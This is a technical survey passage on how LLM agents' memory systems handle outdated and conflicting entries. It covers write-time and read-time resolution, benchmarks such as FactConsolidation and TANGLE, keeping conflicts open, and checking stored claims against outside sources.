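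Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested how removing outdated memory entries affects accuracy when some entries are mislabelled. The experiment gave models about ten memory entries per question, labelled each one as current, superseded, expired and so on, and removed the outdated ones before the model answered. With perfect labels, removal raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points compared with showing every entry without labels. When about half of the labels were replaced with wrong ones, removal lowered accuracy by about 18 points. In a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 40% corruption, removal still raised accuracy by 10.7 points when the errors left outdated entries in, but lowered it by 3.3 points when the errors took current entries out.

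So keeping everything is the better policy only when the judge's label accuracy is below a break-even point, which was roughly 67% to 76% depending on the model. Marking an entry as outdated avoids deleting it, but a wrong mark can still mislead the reader. When 61% of the labels were right, GPT-4o-mini did 11.8 points worse with every entry kept and labelled than with no labels.

Waiting also gives the agent the question, which often shows which version the person wants. Someone who asks where to send the projector wants Room B, while someone who asks which room was on the first invitation wants Room A. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a memory system that normally uses the question to curate its entries. Without the question, its accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points on three benchmarks. Removing its forgetting step lowered accuracy even more, by 23 to 33 points, so an agent that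 waits for the question still has to choose between versions once the question arrives.

Models also improve, and keeping both entries lets a better model reconsider them a year later. If a small model had deleted Room A by mistake, the better model couldn't restore it.

### Mem0 stops editing its memories

Mem0's 2025 design had a model choose among ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP. In April 2026 the company replaced that step with one that only adds. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives the reasons: comparing new facts with stored ones was slow, updates sometimes erased important details, and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The company's example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. With both locations stored, an assistant can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York and "your current location" means San Francisco.

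In the new process described in Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, Mem0 first fetches ten related memories so that the model can avoid duplicates, then makes a single model call that extracts every new fact. It discards any fact whose text exactly matches a stored one, saves the rest, and links memories that mention the same person, place or thing. According to the guide, the model can now concentrate on the input "rather than diffing against existing state".

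This moves the difficulty to retrieval. The open-source version selects candidates by embedding similarity, then adjusts their order using keyword and entity matches. None of these signals would help choose between the two rooms, since both entries mention the planning meeting. The hosted version also uses time to rank results, according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide.

The company reports large gains on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks that ask questions about long chat histories. These are its own figures, for the hosted version:

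| | Old algorithm | Add-only algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, overall | 71.4 | 92.5 |
| LongMemEval, overall | 67.8 | 94.4 |
| LongMemEval, facts that changed | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| LongMemEval, what the assistant itself said | 46.4 | 98.2 |

The migration guides list slightly lower totals, 91.6 and 93.4, and put extraction time at about one second, down from two.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from leaving old facts unchanged, because the same release also added keyword and entity matching and began storing what the agent says, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3". Storing the agent's statements probably explains most of the jump in the bottom row. The 14-point gain on changed facts is the most relevant one, but better search may account for much of it.

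Mem0 also tested the new algorithm on BEAM. With histories of one million tokens, it scored 65.0 on updated knowledge but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. With ten million tokens, the scores were 75.0 and 32.5. An add-only store can evidently keep both sides of a contradiction while the model that answers from it still handles the contradiction poorly. The store also keeps growing, and Mem0 suggests expiry dates or periodic cleanup for developers who need to limit its size.

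### Using dates to rank entries and to read them

Timestamp reranking is the simplest way to use dates. The system retrieves entries by similarity and then sorts them from newest to oldest. This puts Room B first, but if the search also returned this morning's note about lunch, that irrelevant note would rank above it.

Recency weighting is gentler. It adds a bonus for freshness to the similarity between query $q$ and entry $e$. A common form is

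$$\text{score}(q, e) = \alpha \cos(q, e) + (1 - \alpha)\, 2^{-\Delta t / h}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the entry's age, $h$ is the half-life of the bonus and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts. Take $\alpha = 0.7$ and a half-life of 14 days. On Thursday, Room A is three days old and has a freshness of 0.86, while Room B is one day old and has 0.95. After weighting, Room B leads by 0.027, which is enough to win unless Room A's cosine similarity is higher by about 0.04.

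A year later, the bonus for both entries is close to zero, and their order again depends on how they happen to be worded. Recency weighting also pushes down old facts that are still true, such as a peanut allergy the user mentioned once. A longer half-life would push the allergy down less, but it would also shrink Room B's lead on Thursday. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) cites work by Matthew Grofsky in which a light recency weight helped a system find fresh facts but worked less well for following broader changes over time.

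The system can also print each entry's date and let the model reading them compare the dates. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested this in a simulated household where each object moved one to eight times. The store mixed each object's moves with those of four other objects. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then received the ten most similar entries and had to say where the object was now.

| Times the location changed | No order shown | Each entry numbered by arrival | Object's moves given in order |
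|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The search almost always returned the entries the model needed, so the errors came from putting them in order. Numbering the entries helped a lot, but the model still got over a third of the answers wrong after eight changes. A store that had updated the location at each write gave the correct answer every time. These results count against having a small model read many dated entries. They count less against read-time resolution in general, because a program can sort entries by number with very little computation, as long as it can identify which ones are about the right object.

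### Structured assembly

Reddy and Challaram split the work along that line. A model lists every retrieved claim that answers the question, without choosing among them, and a separate step applies the rule. In their notation, $E$ is the extraction step, $R$ the retrieved text, $K$ the list of candidates and $A_\pi$ the step that applies policy $\pi$:

$$K = E(q, R), \qquad \hat{y} = A_\pi(K)$$

Here the policy is to take the candidate with the highest serial number, where a higher number means a newer claim. Suppose the assistant's store contains these entries among many others:

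| Serial number | Claim |
|---|---|
| 14 | The planning meeting is in Room A |
| 33 | Tom manages Room B |
| 52 | The planning meeting is in Room B |
| 68 | The budget meeting is in Room C |
| 75 | Ana manages Room B |
| 81 | Priya manages Room A |

A single-hop question needs one fact. If someone asks where the planning meeting is, the algorithm does the following:

1. Keyword search returns the ten best matches, which probably include entries 14, 52 and 68.
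2. The model lists those whose subject and relation both match the question, giving (14, Room A) and (52, Room B). It leaves out entry 68, which is about another meeting.
3. Code picks the highest serial number and returns Room B. If the list is empty, it returns "no answer".

A multi-hop question needs several facts in a chain. For "Who manages the room where the planning meeting is?", the model splits the question into "Which room is the planning meeting in?" and "Who manages {answer 1}?". The prompt forbids more than one relation per step, because GPT-4o-mini otherwise tends to put several in one step. The algorithm then runs the single-hop procedure on the first part, gets Room B and puts it into the second. The search for Room B's manager finds Tom and Ana, and Ana has the higher number.

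Settling each conflict before moving on matters here because a system that collected every manager and took the newest would answer Priya, who manages the room the meeting has left. But if the algorithm finds nobody who manages Room B, it returns the last answer it has, so it would reply "Room B" to a question about a person.

### The FactConsolidation task

The main test of these methods is the FactConsolidation task in MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025). The task pairs each true statement with a made-up replacement and numbers the statements so that the replacement comes later. The lists come in four lengths, from 455 statements (about 6,000 tokens) to 18,332 (about 262,000), each with 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions.

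The prompt tells the model that newer facts have larger serial numbers and that it should answer from the list, not from real-world knowledge. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reproduces the wording, including an example that answers a question about the president of Russia with "Donald Trump". So the model has to ignore both the older statement and what it learned in training.

These are scores on the longest list:

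| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 7% | 3% |
| Mem0, 2025 version | 18% | 2% |
| Keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves through a graph | 54% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, reading as much of the list as fits | 60% | 5% |
| Structured assembly, GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 27% |
| Structured assembly, GPT-4o | 93% | 41% |

In the version of the benchmark that Reddy and Challaram used, no memory or retrieval system exceeded 54% on single-hop questions, and none of the 22 systems exceeded 7% on multi-hop ones. The current version adds GPT-5-mini, which reads the whole list and scores 78% on single-hop questions and 28% on multi-hop ones.

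Zep and Mem0 settle conflicts at storage, but Qin and Lu's tests suggest that their low scores come mostly from failing to take in the facts. Running on Qin and Lu's small model, Mem0 recorded the change in only 8.6% of the cases where a later fact replaced an earlier one. On the shortest list, Zep's single-hop score rose from 15% to 77% when a 35-billion-parameter model extracted its facts instead of a 4-billion-parameter one. The table therefore provides little evidence about when to settle a conflict.

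Single-hop and multi-hop questions are difficult for different reasons. When Yang scored retrieval alone, the answer was among the top ten results for every single-hop question but only 17–37% of multi-hop ones. A search for the manager of the meeting's room can miss the entry about Room B's manager because the query doesn't mention Room B. Qin and Lu found that numbering the entries in a keep-everything store raised single-hop accuracy to 90–94% but left multi-hop accuracy at 8–14%.

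The best results since then come from *Contract Memory Compiler* (2026), whose system resolves conflicts before following the links between facts. Averaged over the four lengths, it answered 97.25% of single-hop and 78.25% of multi-hop questions. In the same comparison, an adapted version of Reddy and Challaram's pipeline, using the newer model HY4-preview, scored 98.00% and 60.75%. The pipeline had averaged 94.8% and 51.5% with GPT-4o, and 78.0% and 30.2% with GPT-4o-mini. These gains support the argument that a store of unresolved claims becomes more useful as the models reading it improve.

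Scores on this task need to be interpreted with care, however, because much of it is bookkeeping on sentences with a fixed form, which real conversations don't have. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps the latest value of each fact and looks up the answer without a language model. It scored 88% and 36% on the longest list, above every memory system in the original comparison.

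They also found that some expected answers break the stated rule. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, yet the expected answer is New Delhi. On the longest list, 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions have an expected answer that doesn't follow from the latest facts. A system that followed the rule perfectly would score about 66% on that list and about 85% across all four lengths. These limits make 41% a better score than it first seems and leave little room for improvement above 78.25%.

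Giving a capable model the whole list is not enough either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98% of single-hop questions on the 64,000-token list but 65% on the longest list. Its multi-hop score fell from 71% to 9%.

### Where the gain comes from

Reddy and Challaram ran a controlled comparison on the single-hop questions. Every version used GPT-4o-mini and the same ten retrieved facts.

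| | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists candidates, model picks the newest | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists candidates, code picks the newest | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

The full method gains 10.8 points on average and 21 on the longest list. Having code make the final choice accounts for only about 2 of the 10.8 points, and adds nothing on the longest list. So the model can compare serial numbers well enough once it has a clean list, but it does worse when it must also find the relevant facts, ignore its own knowledge and write the answer at the same time.

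The other 8.8 points are harder to attribute because the direct version used a different prompt and output format, and a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.7 where the others used 0. Separating the tasks plausibly explains most of the gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

FactConsolidation also makes the final choice easy, because most facts have only two versions. Among the 205 cases with at least two candidates, code chose correctly 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. Code may matter more when a fact has changed many times, since Qwen3-4B did badly with eight changes of location. A developer can also inspect and test a rule written in code, which is useful even if the rule is no more accurate than the model.

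### Conversations without serial numbers

LongMemEval is closer to what a personal assistant faces because it uses dated chats instead of numbered facts. Reddy and Challaram tested structured assembly on 45 of its knowledge-update questions, which ask about facts that changed during the chats. It got 26 right, and direct answering got 29. The difference is well within chance ($p = 0.45$), and a test this small could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

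Of the five questions that only direct answering got right, three were yes-or-no questions for which the pipeline returned the supporting fact instead of an answer, a formatting failure that a better last step could fix. The other two were about the past. One was about the value just before the current one, and the other required counting over an earlier period, so taking the newest value is the wrong rule for both.

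Qin and Lu's results on 78 LongMemEval questions of the same type give the read-time view more support. Their reader answered 69.2% correctly when it worked from retrieved passages of the original chat. When it could use only facts that the system had extracted and settled at storage, it answered 52.6% correctly, or 61.5% with a larger extraction model. People often mention a change in passing, as in "beat my PB of 25:50", and the extractor missed many of these remarks. This supports keeping the original messages, since an add-only store of extracted facts, like Mem0's, would lose the same remarks.

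### What these methods assume

Read-time methods depend on reliable version markers. FactConsolidation supplies a serial number with every fact and an explanation of the numbers in the prompt. An ordinary memory entry may have no date, or only the date when the agent recorded it, which can make an outdated claim look like the latest one.

They also assume that all the candidates are about the same fact. In a check of about 30 wrong answers, Reddy and Challaram attributed roughly a quarter to confusing one subject with another and another quarter to misjudging whether a relation matched the question. In Vinayaka's tests on FactConsolidation, a rule that kept only the newest claim made this kind of mistake worse. GPT-4o-mini often grouped different relations from a multi-hop question together, so the rule discarded facts that nothing had replaced. Accuracy was 4% with the rule, against 9% when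 the model saw every claim. When Vinayaka had the model extract facts one step at a time, accuracy with the rule rose to 28%, against 14% without it. But Vinayaka had tuned the prompt on those questions, and a follow-up on new ones was inconclusive.

Finally, taking the newest value only suits questions about the present. If someone asks where the meeting used to be, a system can apply a different rule to the same list of candidates, such as taking the second-newest value, but it must first recognise what kind of question it was asked. No rule helps if two colleagues name different rooms on the same morning. Code that takes the highest serial number will still return one of the rooms, with no sign that the other was just as likely.

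## Third view: keep the conflict open until more is known

Suppose two colleagues write to the assistant within the same hour. One says the planning meeting is in Room A, the other says Room B, and neither is organising it. An assistant that keeps the conflict open stores both claims with their senders and marks the room as disputed. When someone requests the projector for the meeting, it explains that the room is disputed and asks for the organiser's answer instead of choosing a room.

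Write-time and read-time resolution settle conflicts at different points, but both require the agent to choose one claim. Sometimes nothing the agent knows favours either claim. If it names a room anyway, it will be right about half the time, and the person relying on the answer can't tell when. Choosing one claim also loses information when both are true, as when each room is for a different kind of meeting.

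### Reasoning from contradictory reports

In *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977), the philosopher Nuel Belnap considered this problem for a computer that answers questions using what several people have told it. Such a computer often holds contradictions. Two ordinary causes are data-entry mistakes and the use of several sources, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paraconsistent Logic*.

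In classical logic, one contradiction is enough to ruin the whole store, because it implies every other sentence. Let $a$ stand for "the meeting is in Room A" and $h$ for "tomorrow is a public holiday", which nobody has mentioned. The derivation takes four lines:

1. $a$, from the first colleague.
2. $\neg a$, from the second colleague, since the meeting has only one room.
3. $a \vee h$, from line 1, since "$a$ or $h$" is true whenever $a$ is.
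4. $h$, from lines 2 and 3, since one of the two holds and it isn't $a$.

The conflicting claims about a room imply that tomorrow is a holiday, and the same steps would prove that it is not. Logicians call this explosion, and they call a logic that prevents it paraconsistent.

Belnap's logic prevents explosion by giving each claim one of four values. The values record what the computer has heard, not how things are:

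| Value | What the computer has heard |
|---|---|
| True | Someone asserted the claim and nobody denied it |
| False | Someone denied it and nobody asserted it |
| Both | Someone asserted it and someone denied it |
| Neither | Nobody mentioned it |

In the example, $a$ has the value "both" and $h$ has the value "neither". The reports support line 2, because someone denied $a$, and line 3, because someone asserted $a$. They don't support line 4, because nobody has asserted $h$. The contradiction therefore stays confined to the room, and the assistant can still use what it knows about the caterers.

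To get this protection, Belnap's logic gives up an inference that is often useful, the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". For example, if a projector is either in the cupboard or in Room C, and someone has looked in the cupboard and not found it, we would normally conclude that it is in Room C. Belnap's logic doesn't allow that conclusion in general, because the claim that the projector is in the cupboard might have the value "both".

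A memory store that keeps only one current value per fact can't record two conflicting room numbers, so a disputed room number looks the same as a settled one. For agent memory, this is a more useful lesson than the logical rule that a contradiction implies everything. A language model doesn't reason by formal derivation, and is unlikely to infer an unrelated fact from the conflict.

Even four values can be too few when several agents share a store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes computers that report to a server. One may report that a claim is true while another reports that its own sources disagree, and none of the four values captures that combination. Allowing every combination of the four gives sixteen values. A value of "both" also omits who made each claim, when, and under what conditions, and an assistant needs those details to resolve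 the conflict.

### TANGLE: conflicts without a single answer

Yang and colleagues' 541 cases form a benchmark called TANGLE. Each case gives a model 8 to 11 entries about one aspect of an invented person's life, plus six distractors, entries on related topics that don't bear on the conflict. The model then gets a request that reads like an ordinary task but leaves out the detail that would determine the answer.

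In one case, a seasonal firefighter called Greg asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster. His entries show that he usually abstains from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and he declined drinks on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he works the next day, and he doesn't mention tomorrow in his request.

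Since no answer is uniquely correct, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each graded the responses on five behaviours, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the conflict | Setting out which claims are incompatible |
| Explaining its cause | Weighing several explanations against the entries |
| Matching confidence to the evidence | Making advice conditional or tentative where the evidence is unclear |
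| Seeking clarification | Asking for the missing detail and explaining how it would change the advice |
| Staying faithful to memory | Attributing to the person only what the entries support |

These scores are judgements of quality, which vary somewhat from person to person. When two human annotators scored the same 556 records, 59% of their scores matched exactly and 86% were within one point of each other.

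Yang and colleagues ran the test in two tracks. In the first, the model read the curated entries directly. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the same entries into 2,580 conversations spanning 10 to 18 months of each person's life. A memory system then extracted its own entries from those conversations. Comparing the tracks helps show whether an agent lost the evidence or had it and handled it badly.

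Five models took the first track: GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Even the best averaged below 15 out of 20. These are the average scores by kind of conflict:

| What the answer depends on | Cases | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 193 | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Which source is reliable | 227 | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| A habit that keeps changing | 121 | 10.81 | 10.14 |

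Every model scored lowest on seeking clarification. The gap between scores was widest for changing habits, where the models averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but only 0.65 to 0.69 for clarification and 0.65 to 1.03 for confidence. They accurately described how someone had taken up and dropped a routine, then recommended a routine as if it would last.

Adding all six distractors lowered GPT-5.4's average total score on 60 cases from 13.26 to 12.63. The score for perceiving the conflict fell by only 0.09, while the score for clarification fell by 0.20.

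The clarification scores need some caution, because a response that doesn't ask a question gets zero for clarification. A reply that gave Greg complete advice for both a working day and a day off would lose 4 of its 20 points, even though he might find it useful. Every case also contains a conflict, so TANGLE doesn't penalise a model that flags conflicts everywhere.

### Conflicts that memory systems lose

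In the second track, Yang and colleagues checked whether the extracted entries still contained the whole conflict. The entries had to include the sequence of phases for a changing habit, both contexts for a preference that depends on context, and each claim with its source for a disagreement.

| Memory system | Conflicts preserved whole |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
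| MemOS | 46.2% |

In one case, a plant supervisor went through phases of tracking his exercise with a shared app and with a log on the fridge, but now prefers to walk alone without tracking. A memory entry that records only his current preference is accurate, but it leaves out the history that makes the preference uncertain. Letta's entries preserved the full sequence, A-mem's and MemOS's preserved part of it, and Mem0's didn't show the conflict.

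Models recognized and explained a conflict about equally well whichever memory system supplied the entries, as long as those entries preserved the whole conflict. They did worse with every system when only part of it was preserved. Incomplete entries can still support useful advice, but a model that receives only one side of a disagreement can't keep the conflict open.

### Recency, majority and source priority

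Yang and colleagues tried a simple rule on each kind of conflict. They took the newest entry for changing habits, the most common value for preferences that depend on context, and the highest-ranked source for disagreements. All three rules always return a single value, so the design of TANGLE almost guarantees that they fail.

An agent that favors the newest memory treats the latest phase of a habit as permanent. A retired accountant named Ethan asks for a simple way to track his budget. He once logged every expense for about three weeks, gave up, and checked only his bank balance for six weeks. A second attempt at logging lasted two weeks, and a third, with category budgets, lasted ten days. Advising him to set up category budgets would repeat the attempt that just failed, and each attempt has been shorter than the last.

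A majority rule counts how often the memory mentions each preference, which may not match how often each context arises. In 28.0% of the context cases the vote was tied, and in 71.5% the two sides differed by at most one entry. Counting sources can also mislead. In another case, two bank employees tell a shop owner that her account is a business account, but her accountant has a printed summary that classifies it as personal. The second employee may have repeated what the first one saw on the screen.

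Ranking memories by source fails when the usually reliable source may be mistaken. A nurse named Elena asks an agent for safe medication instructions for her daughter. The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen, and according to a daycare log, the child vomited after taking it. Elena says the paediatrician advised alternating ibuprofen with acetaminophen, and she suspects the clinic mixed in another patient's record. Pharmacy records show repeated ibuprofen purchases, which support her account of what she gave but don't show that it was safe. The agent could follow another child's file if it ranks official records first, or recommend a drug that harms the child if it ranks Elena first.

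Looking for opposite words in the entries doesn't solve the problem either. A detector based on this idea found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

TANGLE consists entirely of conflicts without a winner, so none of this shows how often they occur in a real memory. According to Qin and Lu, a store can simply accept nearly every new fact in natural conversations. Trusting the newest entry could therefore be a good rule in most cases but still be dangerous in Elena's.

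### Choosing an action instead of a winner

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent choose what to do about a conflict without first deciding which claim is true. Their Conflict-Aware Action Policy uses two calls to the same model:

$$(z, a) = \pi^{\text{dec}}(M, q), \qquad r = \pi^{\text{real}}(M, q, z, a)$$

The first call reads the memory $M$ and the request $q$, writes a short note $z$ on what is uncertain, and selects an action $a$. The second call writes the response $r$ that carries out the action. For the projector, the six available actions might look like this:

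| Action | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Commit | Books the projector for Room B |
| Conditionalise | Offers Room A for a meeting in person and Room B for a video call |
| Clarify | Asks the user which kind of meeting it is |
| Verify | Asks the organiser to confirm the room |
| Defer | Holds off on the booking |
| Reversible trial | Books Room B on terms that allow a change |

The instructions tell the model to take the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious. The model doesn't receive a label for the kind of conflict.

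Claude Sonnet 5 matched its actions to the type of conflict fairly well. It chose reversible trials in 68% of cases about changing habits, conditional advice in 52% of cases that depended on context, and verification in 74% of disagreements between sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to an answer in 37% of the habit cases and 40% of the disagreements, although TANGLE has no single answer for either. GPT-4o, an older model, gave conditional advice in 68% of the habit cases. Such advice doesn't help much if the person doesn't know which phase comes next.

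Compared with answering directly, the policy improved Sonnet 5's calibration and its coverage of details relevant to the decision, mostly for habits and disagreements. Gemini became better calibrated but covered fewer of those details, so its overall score barely changed. GPT-4o improved in calibration, clarification and faithfulness but remained weakest on habits. The policy also gave each model a second call, so some of the improvement may come from the extra step rather than the list of actions.

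### Contesting a claim and resolving it later

An agent can also record a conflict in its memory, so that it doesn't have to detect the same conflict again at every request. Qin and Lu built a store that does this, and one of their examples is two messages that name different meeting rooms.

For each fact, the store keeps a current value and links it to the values it replaced. When a new claim arrives, a language model picks an operation. ACCEPT makes the new claim current and marks the old one as superseded, while REJECT marks the old one as having been wrong. CONTEST keeps the old value in place, flags it as contested and attaches the new claim as an alternative. Later evidence can trigger RESOLVE, which makes one alternative current and marks the others as contradicted.

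Qin and Lu tested this on 140 simulated cases. In each, two reports gave different locations for an object, with nothing to show which was newer or more authoritative. Eight unrelated events followed, and then a check settled the question.

| Memory | Before the check | Correct after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and resolve | Flagged the conflict in 100% of cases | 97.9% |
| All reports kept as plain text | Noticed the conflict in 96.4% | 57.1% |
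| Graphiti | Kept both reports valid in 10.7% | 39.3% |

A last-write-wins store never recorded a conflict, and its one confident answer was right only by chance. With plain text, the small model reading the reports nearly always noticed that they disagreed but often failed to use the evidence that settled the disagreement.

The links also let the store undo an update, which archiving the old value doesn't guarantee on its own. In a related test, a message identified an earlier update as a mistake but didn't include the value that the update had replaced. The store recovered that value every time, while a version that deleted displaced values never did. Graphiti also kept the old value but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a fact it has marked invalid.

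All 140 conflict cases were genuine conflicts stated in simple sentences, so the high scores don't show that the model can tell a conflict from an ordinary change in real conversation. The model that picks the operation also does so without regard to the source's authority, so an unreliable message can supersede a reliable one.

### Undecided claims in a shared store

When several agents write to one memory, a neutral program can decide which conflicts to leave open. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe the Conflict Resolution Tracer, which sits between the agents and the store and uses no language model. When a new claim contradicts a stored one, the tracer scores each claim $u$:

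$$\Psi(u) = \tfrac{1}{3}R(u) + \tfrac{1}{3}C(u) + \tfrac{1}{3}T(u)$$

$R$ is recency, which halves every 24 hours by default. $C$ reflects the kind of evidence and its relevance, with a base value of 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion. $T$ is the agent's record of being right in that subject area and starts at 0.5. The tracer ignores agents' stated confidence, which they could inflate. It also freezes an entry that agents keep switching back and forth, so that no claim wins by repetition.

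If the two scores differ by at least 0.05, the tracer keeps the claim with the higher score and archives the other. If they are closer, it leaves the stored claim active and saves the new one as a pending alternative.

Suppose one agent reads "Room A" in the room calendar, a database record, and two hours later another reads "Room B" in a document. With equal trust and full relevance, Room A scores 0.78 and Room B scores 0.75, so the tracer leaves the room undecided. If the calendar entry were two days old, it would score 0.55 and the tracer would choose Room B. With these settings, the tracer chooses the document once the calendar entry is about 12 hours older than it, even though a room booking doesn't become less reliable overnight.

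Jlassi and colleagues compared the tracer with a store in which the last write wins. They tested both on Twitter rumours, questions with conflicting web sources, and synthetic personal memories.

| | Rumours | Web questions | Synthetic memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided, tracer | 73.7% | 20.6% | 57.7% |
| Cases decided, last write wins | 100% | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| Correct when decided, tracer | 17.7% | 42.2% | 69.2% |
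| Correct when decided, last write wins | 16.0% | 38.4% | 58.8% |
| Decisions that discarded an available correct value, tracer | not measurable | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Decisions that discarded an available correct value, last write wins | not measurable | 12.2% | 23.3% |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on the synthetic memories, but the tracer discarded correct values significantly less often on both datasets where Jlassi and colleagues could measure this. Coverage on web questions was very low because they set recency and trust to the same neutral value for every source, so most claims ended up with nearly equal scores.

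### Learning when to abstain

An agent may easily resolve a conflict that seems impossible to resolve once it knows how each source tends to err. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people whose lives are recorded in five sources: a long-term profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and a device log. For example, plans and self-reports overstate exercise, while the logs have gaps. A system has to choose among three or four possible answers to each question, or skip it.

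Their trained methods learn from examples with known answers how often source $s$ gives value $x_s$ when the true answer is $v$. Bayes' rule then combines the sources. In its simplest form:

$$P(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_5) \propto P(v) \prod_{s=1}^{5} P(x_s \mid v)$$

A planner that always lists one workout too many is nearly as informative as an accurate one, provided the system accounts for the extra workout. The system skips a question when the probabilities of the leading answers are too close.

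The best trained method was right 80.3% of the time when it had to answer every question. With the option to skip, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The best language model, prompted without this training, scored 70.0% when it had to answer every question. With the option to skip, it still answered 95.4% of the questions, with 71.0% accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 never skipped a question.

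Majority voting scored about 69%, compared with 77.3% for choosing the best single source for each type of question, because several sources with the same bias can outvote an accurate one. Describing the biases to the language models in words raised their scores by only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

These results support abstaining but also count against leaving too many conflicts open. Every question in this study has a correct answer, and at least one source contained it in 93.2% of cases. An agent that treated every disagreement as irresolvable would miss many answers it could have learned to find. But a new personal assistant has no past disputes with known answers to learn from, and real people's biases may be less regular than simulated ones.

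### Would such an agent be any use?

One objection is that an agent that always asks or hedges is useless. Someone who wants a projector doesn't want to discuss whether the agent's memories are reliable, and if the agent asks about every old entry, users will soon ignore its questions.

Yang and colleagues included two controls, one that asks for more information before recommending anything and one that lists the alternatives without choosing. Both avoid an unjustified commitment, but neither necessarily explains the conflict or helps the person make progress. A better response for Elena is to advise her to get the paediatrician's current instructions before anyone changes the medication, since a wrong change could be dangerous, and meanwhile to help the household and the daycare keep a shared record of doses.

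Asking the user is also a mistake when the user doesn't know the answer. Elena can't tell from home whether the clinic mixed up two files, so the agent needs an outside source. Ethan may not know which budgeting method he will stick with, and he would learn more from a short trial than from another question.

The objection has more force against the tracer, which left about 42% of the synthetic memories and 79% of the web questions undecided. On the synthetic memories, it made 759 fewer wrong decisions than the last-write rule but also 583 fewer right ones. If an undecided case counts as zero, the tracer does better overall when a wrong decision does at least about three quarters as much harm as a right one does good. Skipping questions is harder to justify for the trained method for personal sources, because that method was usually right anyway. Skipping removed roughly 13 or 14 right answers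 and about 8 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it helps only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

How cautious an agent should be therefore depends on the task. Jlassi and colleagues suggest setting the tracer's threshold according to how harmful wrong decisions and abstentions would be, with a higher threshold for clinical records than for advice that someone needs quickly. Avoiding a wrong medication instruction easily justifies a delay. A projector in the wrong room wastes a few minutes, so it may be better for the agent to make a provisional booking than to ask.

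An agent that leaves a conflict open also needs a default. If nobody has replied by Thursday morning, the projector still has to go somewhere. Qin and Lu's store and the tracer would both show the older claim as the current value, only because it arrived first.

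## Fourth view: check a stored claim against the world before acting

Suppose the organiser moves the planning meeting to Room B by editing the room calendar and doesn't tell anyone. The assistant's only entry about the location is Monday's note that the meeting is in Room A. Nothing in its memory contradicts that note, so the methods described so far have no conflict to resolve, and the assistant books the projector for Room A. An assistant that checked the calendar before booking would have found the change.

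The main argument for the fourth view is that a memory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong, because nobody recorded a change. Its supporters treat a memory entry as a lead. Before using it, they check it against an outside source that they treat as the authority, such as a calendar, a codebase, a database or the user. This check is called revalidation.

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) warns of "stale-but-confident" memory, where an entry ranks high in searches and the agent has used it many times, but the thing it describes has since changed. The paper recommends deciding how far to trust an entry when the agent is about to use it, and lowering the entry's rank the longer it goes unchecked. The agent should treat an entry as a hypothesis until it has been checked.

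Revalidation also makes conflicts in memory easier to resolve. If the store contains both rooms, the agent can check the calendar for the current one without working out how the conflict arose.

### What to remember and what to look up

Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget*, published in October 2026, describes an architecture based on this idea. In its example, an engineering lead tells an agent that a project called Atlas is due on 15 December, and the agent stores the date. The deadline in the company's project database later changes to 18 November, but a week after the change the agent still answers "December 15".

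The lead has also asked for summaries in the order "impact, owner, next action". Microsoft's design stores this preference because the lead is the authority on it, but it doesn't store the date as a lasting fact. When someone asks about Atlas, a second agent looks up the date in the project database, and the system removes any outdated copy.

The language model can request each of the four operations, but an application layer with fixed policies decides whether and how to carry them out:

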